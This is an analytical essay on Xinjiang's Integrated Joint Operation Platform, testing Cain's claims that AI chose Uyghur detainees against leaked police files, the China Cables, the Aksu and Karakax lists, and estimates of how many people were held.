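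Yang (2019), writing in the Financial Times, found "no evidence so far" that the IJOP used AI to make decisions about individuals, although AI, such as face recognition, helped collect the data. She also explained why it would be hard to build a program that learned to make such decisions. People would first have to decide who counted as a terrorist and give the program examples. The government boasted that Xinjiang had had no terrorist attacks since 2016, so recent examples were scarce. Developers could have used people the police had already detained as examples, but the program would mostly have learned whom the police tended to suspect.

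Even a very accurate program would flag mostly innocent people, because terrorists are so rare. Suppose that 1,000 of Xinjiang's 13 million Turkic Muslims were planning an attack, and that a program correctly classified 99 percent of the attackers and 99 percent of everyone else. It would flag 990 attackers and about 130,000 innocent people, so fewer than one in 100 of those flagged would be planning an attack. Yang argues that a government that doesn't care about accuracy doesn't need AI. Maya Wang of Human Rights Watch has called predictive policing a "pseudoscientific fig leaf" for repression, according to the South China Morning Post's *China's big data policing platform 'arbitrarily' targets Uygurs in Xinjiang*.

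Kang's 2025 investigation provides the closest look at the central software, if he is right that Landasoft supplied it. He drew on internal documents, a leaked copy of Landasoft's program, and interviews with 16 former police officers, officials and engineers from Xinjiang. The program combined police data into a file on each person, with tags such as "went on pilgrimage" and "studied abroad". Administrators then questioned people, calculated risk scores and decided whom to detain. They often used a 100-point scale, with deductions for growing a beard, being between 15 and 55, or being Uyghur. An official could calculate such a score by hand. A machine-learning program could in principle have chosen the traits, but Chinese officials were already suspicious of beards and did not need a computer to single out Uyghurs.

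Kalbinur Sidik, a teacher and one of Kang's witnesses, watched a young official use the software at her district government office in Urumqi in May 2017. The computer showed lists of names and tags such as "Goes out at night" and "unemployed". When the official clicked a button marked "Push Alert", the screen filled with the names of people whom, she said, the authorities would detain and interrogate. The software may simply have searched for everyone with certain tags, or it may have run something more complicated. Sidik could not have told which from the screen. Cain's technology workers, who told him that they didn't fully understand the system, may have been in a similar position.

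Cain also told Congress that people were under surveillance "sometimes without a human to oversee these decisions". The app's forms and Kang's interviews suggest that an official usually made a judgement before anyone was sent to a camp. But officials may not have felt free to disagree with the software. Nureli Abliz, a former engineer for the Xinjiang government who now lives in Germany, told Kang that officers were told that "computers cannot lie" and that the people on the IJOP's lists were "absolutely correct" targets.

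The idea that AI makes the choice is still common. Cota, Elkins and colleagues (2026), in *China's Technogenocide*, a student report from the Jackson School of Global Affairs, call the IJOP "AI-powered" and write that China's surveillance tools often flag people "without any human decision-maker involved". But their case study of the IJOP mostly repeats Human Rights Watch's older findings, which do not show this. There is little newer technical work. Liyanage (2024), in *Tyranny of City Brain*, observed that hardly any study had analysed the technical architecture of China's AI surveillance.

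The IJOP is probably still in use. C4ADS's *Hardwired Repression* (2026) describes it in the present tense as one of the platforms that process data about people in the region, and Cota and colleagues also treat it as current. But the detailed evidence on how it picks people comes mainly from its first few years, and the software may have changed a good deal since. Poor data entry by badly trained officers used to be a major weakness of Chinese police systems, according to the newsletter netaskari, and automatic collection has since become denser and more efficient.

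### Crude or sophisticated?

Cain told the WETA audience in 2021 that the system was "not all that sophisticated". He said its operators had collected so much data, some of it bad, that they couldn't tell the useful data from the garbage. Two years later, he told the Senate that China had created "the world's most sophisticated and terrifying surveillance state".

Both statements can be true, because collecting data and predicting crime are separate tasks. The police could recognise faces, copy phones and store the DNA of millions of people, and still use a list of rules to choose whom to investigate. Yang considers the IJOP's data collection more devastating than its processing. Kang's evidence also suggests the processing was unreliable. Leaked emails show Landasoft's engineers rushing to fix a software bug so that hundreds of people the system had classed as high-risk could be released.

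In his 2023 statement to the senators, Cain left out the crude algorithm and the bad data, and argued that America should keep its most advanced technology away from China. A senator who read only that statement could easily have concluded that advanced AI had been used to choose the detainees.

### Can a system that predicts badly still control people?

Cain thinks the system's failures made it stronger. In the WETA talk, he called the police state "perfect because of its imperfections". If it worked perfectly, he argued, people would figure out how it worked and find ways to stay out of the camps. Because they can't, they fear everything and inform on each other. He adopts his Uyghur assistant's comparison of the system to the panopticon, a prison that the British philosopher Jeremy Bentham imagined as a ring of cells around a guard post. The prisoners cannot see into the post, so they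 have to behave as if the guard were always watching.

The comparison fits some of what former residents describe. One man told Human Rights Watch that people did not know which apps or websites the police considered unlawful, and many interviewees said they avoided saying anything of substance to neighbours or relatives. A Uyghur man told Yang that he could now pray only at home, and that even there "they" would know. Yang points out that a government trying to end customs doesn't need to watch everyone, as long as people believe it does.

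Prisoners in Bentham's panopticon know the rules and are unsure only whether they are being watched, so a prisoner who always obeys is safe. In Xinjiang the rules were uncertain too, and some were impossible to obey. People could not stop being Uyghur or being 30 years old, and the app also sent officials to investigate people merely because a relative had a new phone number. This uncertainty can make people withdraw from ordinary life, as Cain's refugees did when they became afraid to vary their daily routine. But it also gives them less reason to comply, because compliance may not save them. If the authorities had only wanted people to stop praying, a clear, reliably enforced ban would probably have worked better.

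The fear also came from what people had seen happen. A man whom Human Rights Watch calls Alim set off an alarm at a shopping mall about a week after police released him from detention. The police told him they updated the list every day and advised him to avoid public places. After a second alarm at a checkpoint, he stayed at home for weeks.

Schluessel sums up Cain's account of the IJOP with the programmers' saying "Garbage in, garbage out". The saying applies to written rules as much as to learned patterns, since a false report from a neighbour triggers a rule just as a true one does. The authorities gave people reasons to report too much. Yang describes groups of ten households whose members had to inform on each other, and Cain says people made up stories about their neighbours to look more trustworthy themselves. Since 2014 the authorities have also sent 200,000 officials to visit families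 regularly. The app scored officials on how well they completed their tasks, and those who fell short could be suspected of disloyalty. Schluessel is less convincing when he writes that advances in neural networks made it possible to combine Xinjiang's separate systems into the IJOP. Police can join databases by matching ID numbers, which is how the app linked its data to people.

It is less clear whether anyone intended the system to frighten people by being unpredictable. Schluessel says it would be reasonable to assume so, but he thinks the book points instead to blunders by officials who had come to believe their own propaganda. Cain told Congress that the technology "was designed to force them to deny their own reality", but he offered no document to support this. The app looks more like the work of officials who hoped to find suspicious people. It gave investigators menus of innocent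 explanations for high electricity use and for driving someone else's car, which officials would have had little reason to include if they had only wanted to spread fear.

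## Did the technology send people to the camps?

Cain links software and detention most directly in his prologue. In it, the AI determines that a man will commit a crime and recommends sending him to a camp, and the police agree and drive him away. Elsewhere he claims less. In the WGLT interview, he says officers visit and question the people the platform picks out, and take only some of them to camps. He told senators in 2023 that the detentions happened "with the help of" AI surveillance. In the WETA talk, he said the authorities sent people to camps "arbitrarily", which could mean that the software's selections were poor or that there was no real selection.

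Many detainees would probably have stayed free without the software if officials simply followed its recommendations. But if the authorities had already decided to lock up a large part of the population, the software mostly affected which people they detained.

### Maysem's detention

Maysem came home to Kashgar every summer while studying in Turkey. In 2016, after the official's visit and the installation of the living-room camera, she had to report to the police station each weekend. Three officers asked her what she had done that morning, whether she read the Quran and why she was studying in Turkey. That September, officials summoned her to a local government office and drove her to one of Kashgar's first re-education centres. They told her she would attend classes for six hours a day and then go home. Within hours they moved her to a higher-security detention centre, where she shared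 a cell the size of a living room with about two dozen women, who had to use a bucket as a toilet. Her mother helped her throughout, and the family found gaps in the bureaucracy that got her out after about a week. She left by bus and returned to Turkey.

Cain does not mention an IJOP flag in any of his public accounts of her story. The official objected to her studies in Turkey and her reading, and neighbours could have reported both. The camera came after the authorities began to suspect her.

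She was also detained early, when the platform was barely running. *The Karakax List* (2020), by Adrian Zenz, who studies Chinese government documents at the Victims of Communism Memorial Foundation in Washington, dates the start of the mass internment campaign to around April 2017. Officials had already been running smaller re-education programmes for several years, and Maysem's case fits that older practice at least as well as it fits Cain's prologue. A year later, the platform might well have picked her out. According to The Irish Times' *China Cables*, in June 2017 the platform produced a list of 4,341 people from Xinjiang who had obtained papers from Chinese embassies and consulates, 607 of them in Turkey.

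### One week in June 2017

The best figures on what happened after the IJOP flagged someone come from the China Cables, secret Chinese papers that the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published in November 2019. One of them, *"Integrated Joint Operation Platform" Daily Essentials Bulletin No. 14*, covers four prefectures in southern Xinjiang from 19 to 25 June 2017. The IJOP gave officials there the names of 24,412 "suspicious persons" that week.

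| What officials did | People | Share of those flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Sent them to "education and training" | 15,683 | 64% |
| Could not detain them for the time being | 5,508 | 23% |
| Put them under preventive surveillance | 2,096 | 9% |
| Detained them as criminal suspects | 706 | 3% |
| Not explained | 419 | 2% |

Being flagged was clearly dangerous, since 83 percent of the flagged people whom officials could detain went to the camps. Officials handled all the cases in a week, so they can't have investigated many people carefully. They treated only 3 percent as criminal suspects, which suggests that they rarely had evidence of a crime, even under China's loose laws on extremism.

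The Irish Times concluded that the authorities thought almost everyone the system flagged deserved detention. This is true only if they had reached a decision about the 5,508 people they couldn't detain, and the bulletin's list of problems suggests that in many cases they hadn't. Some people had moved away, some had phones registered in other names, and some had died and other people were using their ID cards. The list also described public officials and university students as "difficult to handle".

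The results also varied widely from place to place. Officials in Hotan sent 75 percent of the people on their list to the camps and detained another 17 percent as criminal suspects. In Kizilsu they sent 28 percent to the camps. Kashgar received by far the most names but reported no criminal detentions. (The prefectures' totals add up to 200 more than the overall total, so at least one figure is wrong.) The platform may have flagged more serious cases in Hotan, but local officials probably also applied different standards. Such large differences would be hard to explain if a flag had led automatically to a camp.

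Besides supplying names, the software attached tags to people, and the bulletin instructed officials to choose between criminal detention, the camps and milder measures according to how harmful the tags were. Someone with many tags was supposed to get harsher treatment. But officials also had orders to visit homes and ask questions, and a public employee who passed these checks could go free after writing a guarantee. The bulletin doesn't support the claim that the platform substitutes artificial intelligence for human judgement, which James Mulvenon, an intelligence contractor who helped authenticate the papers, made to ICIJ.

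Some flags covered too many people to act on directly. Another bulletin that month counted about 1.87 million Uyghur users of Zapya, a file-sharing app, and the authorities said 32 of them had joined terrorist organisations. Officials could not have detained every user, so they had to narrow the list.

These figures also leave out anyone sent to the camps whom the platform had not flagged. Officials sent 64 percent of the flagged people to the camps, but the share of camp inmates whom the platform had flagged could be much higher or lower.

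### The Aksu List

A leaked spreadsheet from Aksu prefecture connects flags to particular detainees. An anonymous source in Xinjiang sent it to Radio Free Asia in late 2018, and Human Rights Watch analysed it two years later. The spreadsheet, titled "List of IJOP Trainees", has more than 2,000 names, each with the reason for detention and the batch in which the IJOP flagged the person. Exiles from the area recognised 18 close relatives on the list.

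The entry for a woman whom Human Rights Watch calls Ms. T is the clearest support for Cain. The IJOP had flagged her for "links to sensitive countries" because she received four calls from a foreign number in March 2017, and the entry gives their length in seconds. When Human Rights Watch rang the number, Ms. T's sister answered. She said that police had interrogated Ms. T about her around the detention date on the list. A neighbour would have had trouble discovering the four calls, so Ms. T might have stayed free without the surveillance. But a simple written rule about calls from abroad would have been enough to flag her.

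The platform had flagged most people on the list because of their relationships, communications or travel. Officials said they had detained people for reasons including reciting the Quran, having too many children, using Skype and repeatedly switching off a phone. They cited terrorism or extremism for about 10 percent, but did not accuse any of these people of committing or plotting violence. About four in five of them were on the list because of somebody else, such as a relative who had downloaded banned material.

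Some of the reasons can't have come from digital surveillance alone. One man had studied the Quran in the mid-1980s and let his wife wear a veil in the early 2000s. Another had not paid rent on his land. Somebody must have remembered these things or found them in old files. Human Rights Watch concluded that the IJOP "apparently" flagged the people on the list and that officials then evaluated them before sending them to the camps, which is close to what Cain said on the radio. But the list included only people the IJOP had flagged, so it can't show how many others in Aksu were sent to the camps without being flagged.

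### Families and village officials

Officials in Karakax, a county in Hotan prefecture, used another file, the Karakax List, to decide whether detainees could leave. It covers 311 people with relatives who had gone abroad and not returned. Officials described each person's family, neighbours and religious upbringing, and a local body recommended release or further detention. Zenz matched 337 people named in the file to other records, so it is very unlikely that someone made the list up without access to real government data.

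The reasons for detention were often thin. The file gives reasons for 484 people in re-education. Of these, 116 were there as "untrustworthy" persons, and officials described 98 of the 116 mainly by the decade of their birth. For one detainee born in the 1990s, they gave no other reason and noted that the person had no extreme religious thoughts. Anderson, Morgret and Szadziewski, of the Uyghur Human Rights Project, emphasise that local officials made and recorded these judgements. Their examples include people suspected because they had applied for a passport and then not travelled.

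Abduweli Ayup, Cain's collaborator, helped verify names on the list. He said it contained only three cases related to separatism, according to The China Project's *New leaks show how China targeted Muslims for internment*. Amnesty International's *Reasons for detention* found that the reasons former detainees had heard for their detention were broadly consistent with the Karakax and Aksu lists.

Zenz argues that the campaign relied mainly on teams of officials living in the villages. They visited homes by day and met in the evening to discuss whom they suspected. They also entered what they learned into the IJOP, so the warnings it sent to a village could be based on a villager's suspicion. In one village of 154 households in Hotan prefecture, the number of people in re-education rose from six to 21 in 2017. The team there attributed the rise both to notifications from above and to its own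 investigations.

Officials considered families again when deciding whether to release someone. According to the camp manual in the China Cables, they had to check the IJOP for new problems with the detainee or the detainee's relatives, so a person who behaved perfectly in a camp could be kept there because of something a brother had done.

### Quotas and orders from above

An official who had worked with the IJOP told Human Rights Watch in 2019 that he and his colleagues first arrested people suspected of spreading terrorist videos, funding militants or rioting. He said every area then got an arrest quota, and they began arresting people "randomly", including drunkards, lazy people and people who argued in the neighbourhood, and accused them of extremism. ICIJ reports that police in some southern villages had orders to round up nearly 40 percent of adults, but it gives no source for the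 figure.

The same official said that later he and his colleagues often protected people the system had flagged. If it had lost track of a villager, they would ask whether he had just been working in his fields, and when he said yes, they recorded that all was well. So officials sent some unflagged people to the camps and kept some flagged people out, and Cain's prologue doesn't allow for either.

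The pressure came from the national leadership. In 2022 Zenz published an analysis in ChinaFile of the Xinjiang Police Files, which were taken from police computers in two counties. The files include a June 2018 speech in which Zhao Kezhi, the minister of public security, said that President Xi Jinping had ordered the region to enlarge its detention facilities and hire more staff for them. Zhao also said that extremist religious thought had severely influenced more than two million people in southern Xinjiang. He did not say that they would all be detained, but two months earlier one township had ordered the detention of everyone "untrustworthy".

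Where officials had quotas to meet, the quotas determined how many people they sent to the camps, and the IJOP's flags helped determine which people. If the police in Ms. T's area had a quota, then without the IJOP they might have left her alone and taken someone else. Quotas therefore explain the size of the camps in such places better than the software does.

But the platform may also have raised the total, because it made it harder for local officials to do nothing. The regional government sent them names and told them to report what they had done about each one. Zhu Hailun, Xinjiang's top security official, wrote an order on the June 2017 bulletin to intensify the checks and report back. Before the IJOP, an official could have ignored a neighbour's phone call from abroad without his superiors hearing of it. Some officials still resisted. The Party secretary of Yarkand county released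 thousands of detainees, according to Zenz.

### How many people did the authorities detain?

In his 2023 testimony, Cain cites an article by Zenz for his figure of 1.8 million detainees, but the link in his footnote leads to a story about OpenAI. The figure comes from Zenz's *Wash Brains, Cleanse Hearts* (2019), which used leaked spreadsheets for several Uyghur townships, among other sources, and estimated that between 900,000 and 1.8 million people had been in the camps at some point. Cain gives only the top of this range, as does the Radio Free Asia headline *Expert Says 1.8 Million Uyghurs, Muslim Minorities Held in Xinjiang’s Internment Camps*.

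Cain also told the WETA audience in 2021 that 1.8 million people were "currently being detained". Zenz had estimated how many people had ever been in the camps, and by 2021 the authorities had released many of them or moved them to prison.

The population shares are also shaky. Cain told the Senate that 1.8 million people were one-tenth of Xinjiang's minorities. That would require 18 million minority residents, but the region has only about 15 million Muslims. Zenz's own percentages are a little odd, because his range of 7.7 to 15.4 percent of Turkic adults implies 11.7 million adults, which is closer to the number of Uyghurs of all ages.

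The Police Files provide a better check. They include records on about 286,000 people in Konasheher county, near Kashgar, nearly everyone who lived there. Zenz (2023), in *The Chinese Communist Party (CCP)’s Policies in Xinjiang*, reports that between 12.1 and 12.5 percent of the county's minority adults were in a camp, detention centre or prison in 2018, and takes this as support for a regional total of one to two million. The campaign was probably harsher in the south, so applying Konasheher's rate to all of Xinjiang may exaggerate the number locked up at one time, but the records also miss people who had already been released or not yet detained. A total of about a million seems well supported, and Cain's 1.8 million is possible but near the high end.

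Zenz produced the estimate and also analysed most of the leaked files, so the estimate and the files are not entirely independent evidence. The China Cables and the Karakax List also came through the same exile, Asiye Abdulaheb. But the Aksu List and the Police Files reached researchers by other routes and describe much the same system.

### Beijing's account and what came after the camps

The Chinese government called the China Cables "pure fabrication and fake news". Its embassy in London said there were no detention camps, only vocational centres for preventing terrorism, where trainees learned Mandarin, law and job skills and could go home regularly. But under the camp manual, staff had to double-lock dormitory doors, prevent escapes and hold people for at least a year. The government did face a real threat, as Uyghur attackers had killed dozens of civilians in Chinese cities from 2013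 onwards. When ChinaFile asked in 2022 about Xi's role, the embassy in Washington sent a statement praising "effective deradicalization measures".

In August 2022 the UN human rights office concluded that China's arbitrary and discriminatory detention of Uyghurs and other Muslims may amount to crimes against humanity. Unlike Cain, it did not call the treatment genocide. China rejected the assessment as disinformation.

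By then the authorities had wound down most of the camps. Satellite images show that officials removed the fences and watchtowers from three camps in Karakax in the first half of 2019. About 74 percent of the 311 people on the Karakax List were eventually recommended for release, but release often meant assignment to a factory. Ms. T's sister heard that Ms. T was working in a factory five days a week and could go home only at weekends, and believes she is there against her will.

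Other detainees went to prison. Between April 2018 and June 2019, the authorities added eight buildings to a detention centre next to one of the Karakax camps. Zenz told Congress in 2023 that many Uyghur intellectuals and community leaders had received sentences of around 20 years. According to QOSHE's *Xinjiang’s Repression of Uyghurs Has Evolved, Not Ended*, quotas returned in 2023, this time for short-term detention. To meet them, local officials searched the previous ten years of residents' lives for any sign of disobedience.
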